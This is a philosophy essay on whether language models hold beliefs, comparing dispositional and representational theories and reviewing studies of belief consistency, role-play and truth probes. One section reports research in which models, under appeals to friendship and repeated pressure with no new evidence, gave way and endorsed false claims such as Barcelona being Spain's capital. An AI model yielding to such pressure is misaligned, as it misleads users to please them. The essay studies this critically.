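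In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished between dispositional beliefs, which a person already holds, and dispositions to believe, which are only a readiness to form a belief. Eve has a dispositional belief that birds are cute even while she is thinking about something else. People who know the rule for divisibility by 3 but have not yet applied it to 112 have only a disposition to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

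Audi's distinction matters for language models because many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model might work out cobalt's position by recalling that manganese has atomic number 25, adding two and recalling which element is number 27. Its correct answer would then show that it could come to believe* something about cobalt's position, not that it already did. The fact about Paris seems to be available without such work. An experimenter could try to separate the two cases by asking for immediate answers, or by setting tasks in which the fact matters but nobody mentions it. A model that already had the belief* should use it in both situations. The distinction would still be unclear in some cases, because a model that derived a fact very quickly and reliably would have much of the pattern for believing* it.

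### Whether the pattern includes conscious experience

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call a dispositional theory "narrow" if it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences and "wide" if it includes them. Stalnaker and Marcus held narrow theories, while Schwitzgebel's is wide. Narrow theories therefore allow that a network that is not conscious could fully believe that Paris is the capital of France, while Schwitzgebel's does not.

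Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that narrow theories already allow some AI systems to have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a language agent, a program that combines a language model with text files recording its observations, goals and plans. In an experiment by other researchers, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. This is the kind of behaviour Stalnaker's definitions require, because the agent did what would bring about a party if its beliefs were true.

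The example is less helpful for the question about weights, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best candidate for the agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. That makes the agent more like a program with a database than a bare network. They have shown that narrow dispositionalism allows for artificial believers, but not that weights alone can produce enough of the pattern of dispositions.

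Narrow theories may also count too many systems as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals. A narrow theorist could exclude such programs by requiring a richer pattern of dispositions. But requiring dispositions to move a body around a shared world would exclude every text-only chatbot, however well it answered questions.

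Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account because people care about it when they attribute beliefs. He imagines someone who behaves exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous but who, on seeing them, feels secret delight or hears only the sound of a trumpet. Few people would be comfortable saying that this person finds them hideous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens made contact with humanity, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

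Schwitzgebel's cases show that the wrong experiences can count against a belief, but not that a believer must have experiences. A person's delight at the dungarees conflicts with their other dispositions, whereas a system with no experiences has no such conflict. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions about such a system probably differ. Experience also matters more to some beliefs than to others. Finding something hideous is largely a matter of feeling, but many people can believe for years that Paris is the capital of France with only occasional surprise or inner speech. Even on a wide theory, then, an unconscious network might come closer to having the belief about Paris than the one about the dungarees.

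Belief* avoids the dispute, and Schwitzgebel expects it to be useful in practice. He describes a robot that fetches pills for a nurse. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot goes to the old drawer, tells people the pills should be there and starts a search. It would be natural to say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find the asterisk hard to pronounce and will eventually drop it, which will change the meaning of "belief".

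But belief* cannot replace belief in the four-step argument, because step 1 would then be true by definition and a representationalist could accept the conclusion without changing their view. Saying that a network believes* that Paris is the capital may mean just what the critic meant by saying that it has only dispositions. To remove the choice between belief and mere dispositions, a dispositionalist has to defend step 1 as a claim about belief, as Schwitzgebel did with Trina and Jordan, or persuade people to change what they mean by "belief".

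### Whether the answers are stable enough

Even if belief does not require consciousness, it requires a stable pattern of dispositions. The clearest recent evidence on changes of wording comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's responses to many different prompts. The paper used three kinds of question: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each kind, it used 500 cases and gave the model 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked how likely something was, others asked for a decision, and others offered a bet or stated how bad different mistakes would be.

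Smolin and Wilder gave each case a number z between 0 and 1, representing how strongly the model believed that, for example, the player was the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision in response to prompt j, their statistical model was:

log-odds of "yes" = aⱼ + bⱼ × log(z / (1 − z))

Each prompt has its own numbers aⱼ and bⱼ, which are the same for every case, and each case has a single z that applies to every prompt. If a language model's answers depended mainly on the wording of the question, no single z could predict them all. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

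This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a standard measure of how well predictions rank outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The most capable models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two kinds of case and applied it to the third.

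These results are good evidence that a capable model's dispositions towards a proposition can be consistent with one another. The evidence covers information supplied in the prompts, about each patient, player or experiment, and does not directly concern facts such as the one about Paris. Consistency may also have several parts that do not improve together. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent in logical conversations but also increased their logical failures.

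Models seem to have more trouble with commitments they have not put into words. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a game like twenty questions to test whether a model would stick to an unstated choice throughout a conversation. They concluded that current models often lack a stable internal state to keep their answers consistent. This is evidence against crediting a model with a belief about which object it has "chosen", since it may not have settled on one. It is weaker evidence against a belief about Paris, because many training examples could have fixed that answer in the weights.

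Conversational pressure poses a more serious problem. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models into accepting five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, holding five conversations with each model about each claim. The models began by rejecting the claims. The researchers then told the models they were only repeating their training data, appealed to friendship and trust, exploited earlier concessions and criticised how the models argued. They did not offer evidence about the Earth's shape or Spain's capital. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

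Sokol and colleagues got every model to give in. All eight October models gave in to appeals to friendship and trust, usually after three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers argued that friends should trust each other. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals and gave in only after longer philosophical challenges. In supplementary notes to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in all five subjects, so the strongest models' resistance seems to depend on how far the questioner pushes them.

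Schwitzgebel cites this work as a caution about his own claim because the example about Spain is so close to the one about France. The work bears directly on his fifth condition, because the models changed their answers without receiving new evidence. But Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in even one of the five conversations, and they did not report how often each outcome occurred. They were also testing for "core" beliefs, by which they mean beliefs that many others depend on and that a person therefore protects even when unable to answer an argument against them. A model could have ordinary beliefs without having core beliefs.

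A dispositionalist can also treat these failures as excused. People sometimes agree with a persistent friend about the shape of the Earth to end an argument, without changing their minds. Excused failures tend to be local, and these are too, since the same model rejects the claim again in a new conversation. Sokol and colleagues tried to rule out polite agreement by telling the models not to accept the claims hypothetically, but they acknowledge that a model might have been pretending without saying so.

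However, the excuse is less convincing because no model, at the point of giving way, admitted that it could not answer the argument while continuing to hold that the Earth is round. Many people would probably do this, although Sokol and colleagues did not test any people. If so, the models lack a disposition that belongs to the human pattern, which is some reason to call them in-between believers during such conversations. The evidence for the rest of the pattern outside these conversations remains.

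Giving a model a role can change its answers even faster. If a user asks a chatbot to speak as Aristotle, it will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, argues that if a single prompt can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, they are better described as predictions about what would suit the context.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated how deep such reversals go. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a network's activations whether a statement is true. They scaled the results so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1.

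Prompting a model to play a character reliably changed its output but had little effect on how the probe classified the statements. Further training on 300 examples of a character's speech also had little effect, raising the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05 in the larger of two models. When asked whether it was sure of one of these claims, the model stood by it only 14.2 per cent of the time. Role-play did have some effect inside the model, since the probe rated falsehoods as less false when the character would have accepted them than when the character would have rejected them. The probe might also be tracking something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

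A superficialist gives less weight to the probe than to the model's failure to defend the claims. A model that speaks as Darwin but gives up the aether when challenged has only a few of the dispositions that make up belief in it. The model can therefore keep its ordinary belief about light while playing Darwin, as an actor keeps their own beliefs while playing a role.

Assigned roles have more influence on a model's broad outlook. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave psychological surveys to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One survey asked whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model took it ten times, and its scores varied little. The answers about waffles in 2025 were much less consistent, although fixed options make consistency easier. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher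 had no effect on these scores, and telling it that it was a tax accountant had only a small effect. The roles made more difference on a second survey, which had 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality. When told they were philosophers, for instance, the models moved towards the view that reality is spiritual.

Step 3 requires only that a network have enough of the pattern for some propositions. Well-known facts are much better candidates than opinions about the nature of reality, and the evidence that networks have the pattern for such facts has strengthened as models have improved.

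### What has the dispositions

If the pattern is present, something must have it, and the natural candidates are the model with its fixed weights, the assistant character that training has produced and the particular conversation a user is having. Chalmers considers this problem in a 2025 paper, which first sets aside whether language models have real beliefs. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that P if an observer can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Philosophers called interpretationists think that this is all there is to belief, but people can use Chalmers's term whatever their theory of belief.

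Chalmers acknowledges that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that the notion does too little to distinguish a modern model from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Schwitzgebel's five conditions are more selective, since ELIZA had no stable answers to factual questions. But a critic can grant that the network has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it believes anything, as with belief* in the four-step argument.

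The term lets Chalmers ask what has the quasi-beliefs. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he looks for something that actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts throughout the conversation, is a single unified system, and has a coherent set of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that match the ones it appears to have. Chalmers thinks the model fails because it is an abstract mathematical object that does not change during a conversation and produces wildly different behaviour in different contexts. A particular computer also fails, because a company may process successive messages on different machines, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.

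Another candidate is a "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever machines it uses. But a chatbot service can switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of instances in which each inherits the conversation so far from the one before. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the things people talk to as virtual entities tied to these threads of memory.

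The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this claims too much. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on values it computed for earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicting a word after 100 earlier ones involves 64,000 such links to the earlier text. They take this as support for the virtual instance. The argument shows that successive steps are causally connected in detail, but a computer could discard those values and recompute them from the transcript and the weights without changing the system's dispositions. For a dispositionalist, the links therefore do little to settle who the believer is.

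In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) attribute any beliefs to the character that emerges from the exchange between user and model. They think this character may really have beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the opposite view, that the assistant is a fictional character whose mental states are no more real than those of a character in a novel.

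Training can make a character more than a temporary role. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained the larger model more deeply, on a written account of a character's outlook and the character's reflections about itself, it defended the character's false beliefs 62.3 per cent of the time. Its probe scores also rose by 0.124, more than twice the rise after the lighter training. Something similar may be true of the assistant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained as an assistant described the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the version that had only learned to predict text. Some quasi-beliefs therefore seem to belong to the trained character rather than to everything the original network could produce.

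The best bearer of a belief may depend on the proposition believed. If a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, only that conversation has the disposition to use the name. An outlook that comes from assistant training belongs most naturally to the assistant. The disposition to answer "Paris" appears across nearly all conversations and most characters, so Chalmers's point about wildly different behaviour has little force here, and there is a good argument that the model itself, as installed on a working computer, has the disposition.

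If Chalmers's threads are the only bearers of belief, then nothing believes that Paris is the capital of France when nobody is using the model, because there is no thread until a conversation begins. The weights would provide only a disposition to produce believers, which resembles Audi's disposition to believe more than a dispositional belief. The four-step argument should then conclude that something running on the weights believes that Paris is the capital, rather than that the weights do.

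## The view that belief requires stored representations

Representationalists reject the first step of the four-step argument, which says that believing something is just having enough of the right dispositions. They think the dispositions are effects of the belief. On their view, an inner representation of Paris as the capital of France causes a person to answer "Paris", to travel there to see the French parliament, and to be surprised by a map that puts the parliament in Lyon. A network could therefore have all of these dispositions and still believe nothing, if it produced its answers without such a representation.

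### From Fodor to the science of belief

Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known form in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Fodor, people think in a "language of thought", whose symbols combine into mental sentences much as words combine into spoken ones. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange contain the same symbol for tigers, which is why both are about the same animals. On Fodor's account, when one person believes that it will rain and another hopes that it will, both have the same mental sentence but stand in different relations to it. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes, with the sentence in the first person's belief box and the second person's desire box.

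The boxes are a metaphor, so the view still needs an account of what it takes for a sentence to be in the belief box. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed in 2018 that psychological findings should determine this. They defend a form of psychofunctionalism, which defines each kind of mental state by the causal role that scientists discover it to have. On this account, a person believes P if they have a structured representation of P that behaves as psychologists have found beliefs to behave. For example, people acquire beliefs automatically, sometimes even from claims they reject. Evidence against a belief makes them uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort in the easiest way, which is often not the most rational. Thinking about a claim repeatedly strengthens their belief in it. Few people would mention any of this if asked to describe a believer, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum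 conclude that an account of belief has to describe the underlying psychology.

### Four commitments

Schwitzgebel calls his target "industrial-strength" representationalism. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* attributes four commitments to it, which are in paraphrase:

- **Presence:** in the standard case, someone who believes P has a representation with the content P somewhere in their mind.
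- **Discreteness:** apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not there. Nobody has 23 per cent of one.
- **Kinematics:** beliefs and desires cause actions, and beliefs cause further beliefs, in virtue of their particular contents or of something in the mind's structure that corresponds to those contents.
- **Specificity:** a rational action or inference comes from activating certain representations and not other, closely related ones.

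Kinematics is central to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's position. They describe beliefs as concrete items that act on one another according to psychological laws. They also appear to accept specificity, since they often explain a person's behavior by saying that one representation became active while another stayed in storage.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are stricter about presence than Schwitzgebel's wording requires. They hold that people literally believe only what they have stored and can infer the rest. Cynthia would then not believe most of the billion propositions about her beer, however quickly she would agree with them. They accept that their theory will often conflict with what people ordinarily say about belief, and they think ordinary opinion should give way to science here. This removes much of the problem of tacit belief, but if Cynthia does not believe that there are fewer than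 100 beers in her fridge, the theory seems to be about something narrower than what her friends mean by "belief".

They are least committed to the claim that belief is discrete. They assume for the sake of argument that there is always a definite answer to whether someone has a given belief, but add that access to a stored representation comes in degrees, as when someone half remembers an old friend's name. So a representationalist can expect a person's behaviour to be as graded as Schwitzgebel says it is, even if a representation is always either stored or not.

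### Conflicted believers

Many representationalists think that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which may contradict one another, rather than in a single belief box, which would seem to make them all available at once. David Lewis recalled that he once believed that a street in Princeton and a nearby railway ran in perpendicular directions, and also that they were parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because he never used all of these beliefs together.

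Representationalists can use fragments to explain some of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. In one, a mother insists that her son does not smoke marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and might well tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel would only describe her mixed dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and that different situations activate different beliefs.

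Schwitzgebel has asked what anyone gains by adding that such a person believes both things. The answer depends on how much independent evidence there is for the fragments. If a psychologist posits a new fragment whenever someone's behaviour is inconsistent, positing fragments only redescribes the inconsistency. The posit explains more if it predicts something new, for instance that a cue which makes the mother suspicious will also bring back other things she learned in the same setting. Lewis and Stalnaker accepted fragmentation without accepting stored sentences, so cases of conflicted belief alone do not show which theory is right, though the representationalist version does at least specify what is divided into fragments.

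### Sorting cards

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most direct experimental argument relies on experiments that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards.

A representationalist can explain the difference in speed by the form of the representations. Someone who has the instruction "spades and clubs" in mind recognizes a spade and finds a match. Someone with the negative instruction also recognizes the spade, but then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. If believing were only being disposed to put certain cards in the pile, the two groups would seem to have the same belief, and the difference in speed would be unexplained.

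This is a problem for a dispositionalist who counts only what people end up doing. Schwitzgebel can respond to it because his account also includes dispositions to think and feel. The negative sorters are disposed to hesitate over a spade and to say "not a diamond, not a heart" to themselves, so he can say that the two groups have partly different beliefs about their task. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this lists the differences without explaining them, and that they come from the extra "not" in one group's representation.

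They are probably right about the explanation, but it is less clear what it shows about belief. If the experimenter had stopped the negative sorters and asked whether clubs go in the pile, they would have said yes after a moment's thought. The two groups seem to agree about where the clubs go but to keep different wordings in mind while they sort. A dispositionalist can accept that people use such representations during a task and still deny that a standing belief consists of one.

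Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to block this reply with the general principle that if representations best explain the central features of belief, then they are part of what belief is. But the principle fails for fragility, because molecular bonds explain why things are fragile, yet things with quite different bonds can all be fragile. The two sides disagree about whether belief is like fragility in this respect, so the principle cannot settle their dispute.

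### Cognitive dissonance

The other main evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants spend a long time on a dull task that included turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid each participant either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next person that the task had been fun. When the participants later rated how much they had enjoyed the task, those paid 1 dollar gave higher ratings than those paid 20 dollars.

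On the standard explanation, participants who received 20 dollars had a good enough reason to tell a small lie. Those who received 1 dollar did not, and their belief that they had lied for almost nothing clashed with their belief that they were decent people. They resolved the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which would mean they had not lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the same idea to the worried mother, who in Schwitzgebel's story also condemns a friend whose child smokes marijuana. They say the topic activates her two conflicting beliefs, and she relieves the discomfort by being harsh about someone else. Schwitzgebel includes this detail because it is true to life, but his theory does not explain it.

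A dispositionalist cannot easily add the effects of cognitive dissonance to the stereotype for a belief, because hardly anyone would guess that a smaller payment makes a dull task seem more fun. It is better to treat dissonance as a discovery about human believers than as part of what makes them believers. Psychologists could likewise discover surprising facts about hot-tempered people without changing what it is to have a hot temper.

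This response is coherent, and it avoids an awkward consequence of psychofunctionalism. Suppose an alien gave up its beliefs whenever it met good evidence against them and never felt any discomfort. It would be strange to deny that the alien had beliefs just because it was more reasonable than we are. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree, they have to say which of the psychological laws are essential to belief and which describe only humans. The choice matters for language models, which might store and use information much as people do while feeling nothing when someone contradicts them.

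But the dispositionalist must still explain why the participants changed their minds, and the standard explanation, cognitive dissonance theory, appeals to a conflict between the contents of two beliefs. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem suggested instead that people may work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. A participant who praised the task for only a dollar might therefore conclude that they must have liked it. This explanation requires an inference but no earlier conflict between stored beliefs. The experimental evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated a related experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Writing such an essay changed attitudes more than writing a neutral one, but people who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than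 people who had less choice, contrary to dissonance theory's main prediction.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also mention the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that someone rejected because it came from a bad source becomes more believable to them over time. They find it unclear how a disposition could grow stronger without being exercised. This is not a serious difficulty, since a disposition can change whenever its categorical basis does. A rubber band left in a drawer, for example, becomes more liable to snap as the rubber ages.

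### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to have no beliefs, although it talks exactly as a thinking person would. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be intelligent, but all the intelligence would be the programmers'. Block concluded that two systems could have all the same dispositions to respond while only one of them was thinking.

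Schwitzgebel can agree that the machine is not a full believer, because it presumably has no conscious experiences. He cannot give this answer about belief*, because the machine would apparently meet all five conditions for believing* that Paris is the capital of France. Dispositionalists such as Marcus, who leave experience out of belief, have the same problem. They can insist that the machine does believe things, or point out that nobody could build it and that intuitions about impossible machines are unreliable, but neither answer is very comfortable.

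Still, the example supports only part of representationalism. The table is full of stored sentences, and "Paris is the capital of France" must occur in it many times, but these sentences do not interact. If an engineer changed "Paris" to "Lyon" in one entry, the machine would give a different answer at one point in one conversation, and its answers everywhere else would stay the same. So the example counts in favour of kinematics, the commitment that beliefs act together because of their contents, and shows that storing a sentence is not enough for belief.

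A language model can't be a table of this kind, because there are far too many possible inputs. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that a prompt has only 20 of them, which is roughly one sentence. The number of possible prompts is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A network with a trillion (10¹²) weights would have one weight for every 10⁸² of these prompts. Most of them are gibberish, and Block's table needs only the sensible ones. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, or 100 million for every weight, and real conversations are often thousands of tokens long. The network must therefore use the same weights to respond to vast numbers of different prompts.

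A language model could still have memorized the answers to very common questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Goldstein and Levinstein describe two experiments in which small networks went beyond the answers they had seen. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When researchers removed all games with one of these openings from the training data, Othello-GPT did just as well on games with the missing opening. Another network was trained to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it did well on both. Researchers found that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them as rotations, after which it discarded the answers it had memorized.

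Networks do not always learn such tidy methods. Later research suggests that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with the help of thousands of rules that each apply to a small range of positions. These rules are much more general than Block's table but much messier than a few principles applied to a model of the board. Showing that a network does not use such a table therefore does not settle whether it contains anything a representationalist would call a belief.

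### What to look for inside a network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe what a representationalist should look for. They recommend looking inside the network because they think its behaviour is a poor guide to what it believes. Economists can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering bets, but a language model cannot receive winnings and may not want them. However, researchers can read and change every activation in a network and observe the effects, which nobody can do with a human brain.

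Their target is an internal representation of truth. This would be a pattern of activations that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the network uses in deciding what to output. It would do roughly the job of Fodor's belief box, since it would distinguish sentences the model accepts from those it merely processes. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, which in a simple version computes

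score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the network's activations at some layer after it has read a sentence. The w's and b are the probe's parameters, which researchers adjust until it scores true sentences high and false ones low. The w's define a direction in the space of possible activations, the supposed "direction of truth".

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether such a pattern is belief-like, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree. **Accuracy** requires the scores to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. The model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well, and a pattern that did not track the truth could not do this. **Coherence** requires the scores to fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high score, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording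 a sentence should change its score little. **Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the activations to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.

**Use** requires the pattern to affect the model's behavior as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers altered its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counted as false, it might recommend a newspaper instead. This criterion rules out information the network carries but never uses.

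Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt it mainly for practical reasons, because researchers who find a uniform pattern can use it to discover what a model believes about new subjects. But a person's brain might encode beliefs about cities differently from beliefs about numbers, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked either. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracks truth differently in different subjects would also have beliefs in some sense.

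The early history of truth probes shows why one criterion is not enough. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two of other researchers' methods. One trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple sentences, perhaps that the words often occur together.

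The other method used no labels and relied on coherence, searching for a pattern that assigned opposite values to a sentence and its negation. It was also unreliable, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are nearly as coherent as truth. Researchers have since found directions that track truth more consistently in more capable models, especially for negated sentences, so the failures of 2023 are better evidence about those probes than about today's networks.

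*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies several flawed assumptions in existing probes and offers a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. A model may have no belief about an unfamiliar statement, but a probe that sorts statements only into "true" and "false" will attribute one to it anyway. Few humans would pass a test of exact probabilistic coherence, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models show little of it either. The paper recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree.

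In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on two parts of a network: the running list of numbers for each token, which every layer revises, and individual "attention heads", the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy and use. Moving the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' subsequent behavior. Coherence was moderate. When the training sentences covered varied subjects, the probes found directions of truth that were consistent across subjects. The results for single attention heads were especially encouraging.

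These results are much better evidence than representationalists had in 2023. The result on use is the most important because it shows that the pattern affects the networks' behavior and is not merely present in them. The result on uniformity is weaker, since a probe trained on many subjects will tend to find whatever they have in common, and the network may also track truth in ways specific to particular subjects.

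Behaviour still matters when researchers look inside a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general procedure in which researchers list the functions of a common-sense psychological state, such as belief, and conclude that a network has the state if they find something inside it that performs them. Much of that list comes from what believers typically do and infer, which is also what a dispositionalist's stereotype describes. Behaviour has also turned out to be more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Smolin and Wilder found that when they asked highly capable models for a probability, the answer was a relatively good measure of the single degree of belief that predicted the models' other responses.

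### Why representationalists may credit networks with beliefs

In practice, representationalism may make it easier to attribute beliefs to machines than dispositionalism does, even though it also requires the right dispositions to have the right inner source. Goldstein and Levinstein think a representationalist can decide whether language models have beliefs more easily than someone who relies on behaviour, because researchers have such good access to the inside of a network. They are hopeful that the models have beliefs, but do not conclude that they do.

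One reason for the hope is that many representationalists do not require conscious experience, so a network with no experiences could fully satisfy their theory, though not Schwitzgebel's. The inner representation also does not have to be a sentence. Fodor added the language of thought to representationalism, but other defenders, such as Fred Dretske, did without it. Even so, models have something like Fodor's reusable symbols. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in which the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. One would expect this if the features represented a proposition rather than a particular wording of it.

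A representationalist can also tolerate unstable answers more easily than a dispositionalist can. When a model playing Darwin says the aether exists while a truth probe still classifies the claim as false, the representationalist can say that the model's belief has stayed the same and only its speech has changed. But Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they ask whether a representation that does not steadily guide behaviour across prompts could count as a belief. If it could not, a representationalist has to care about the same consistency that a dispositionalist does.

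As with Othello-GPT, the main gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show whether the network stores the representations. A truth probe reads the activations a network produces when given a sentence. A high score for "Paris is the capital of France" suggests that the network accepts the sentence at that moment, but does not show that it represented this fact beforehand. To find a standing belief of the kind Fodor described, researchers would have to look in the weights for something that represents Paris as the capital of France and is distinct from whatever represents Madrid as the capital of Spain. The same weights help produce both answers, so there may be no separate item to find.

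## The intermediate view that the dispositions must share an internal cause

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies held that a system tacitly knows a rule when the responses the rule covers have a common cause inside the system. Responses that merely fit the rule are not enough. A network could meet the common-cause condition even if it had no separate stored item for each fact.

Evans introduced the idea in 1981, and Davies developed it in papers from 1987 to 1990. They were interested in how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Philosophers of language construct theories from which the meaning of every sentence in a language follows, but ordinary speakers do not recognise these theories when shown them. Evans wanted to explain how speakers could still, in some sense, know such a theory.

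### Ten names and ten predicates

Evans's example is a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a refers to John and the predicate F means "is bald", so Fa means that John is bald.

One theory of this language simply lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another derives them from 21 basic principles, or axioms. There is one axiom for each of the 20 words and one for combining them. The theory derives the meaning of Fa like this:

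1. The name a refers to John.
2. The predicate F is true of something if and only if that thing is bald.
3. A sentence joining a predicate to a name is true if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to.
4. Therefore, Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

The two theories give the same results for every sentence, so a fluent speaker's responses fit both. But a speaker's responses can fit a theory the speaker doesn't know, just as a cyclist's movements fit the laws of physics even if the cyclist knows no physics.

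Evans defined tacit knowledge of each axiom as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if and only if they have a disposition to judge, whenever they hear a joined to a predicate they understand, that the sentence is true if and only if John has the property the predicate expresses. Someone who had memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences would make the same judgements. As Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Evans therefore used "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the judgements. A speaker who tacitly knows the word-by-word theory has 20 such states, one for each word. Each state helps to cause the speaker's responses to the ten sentences containing that word, so two states are involved in each response. A speaker who has memorised the list has 100 separate states, one for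 each sentence.

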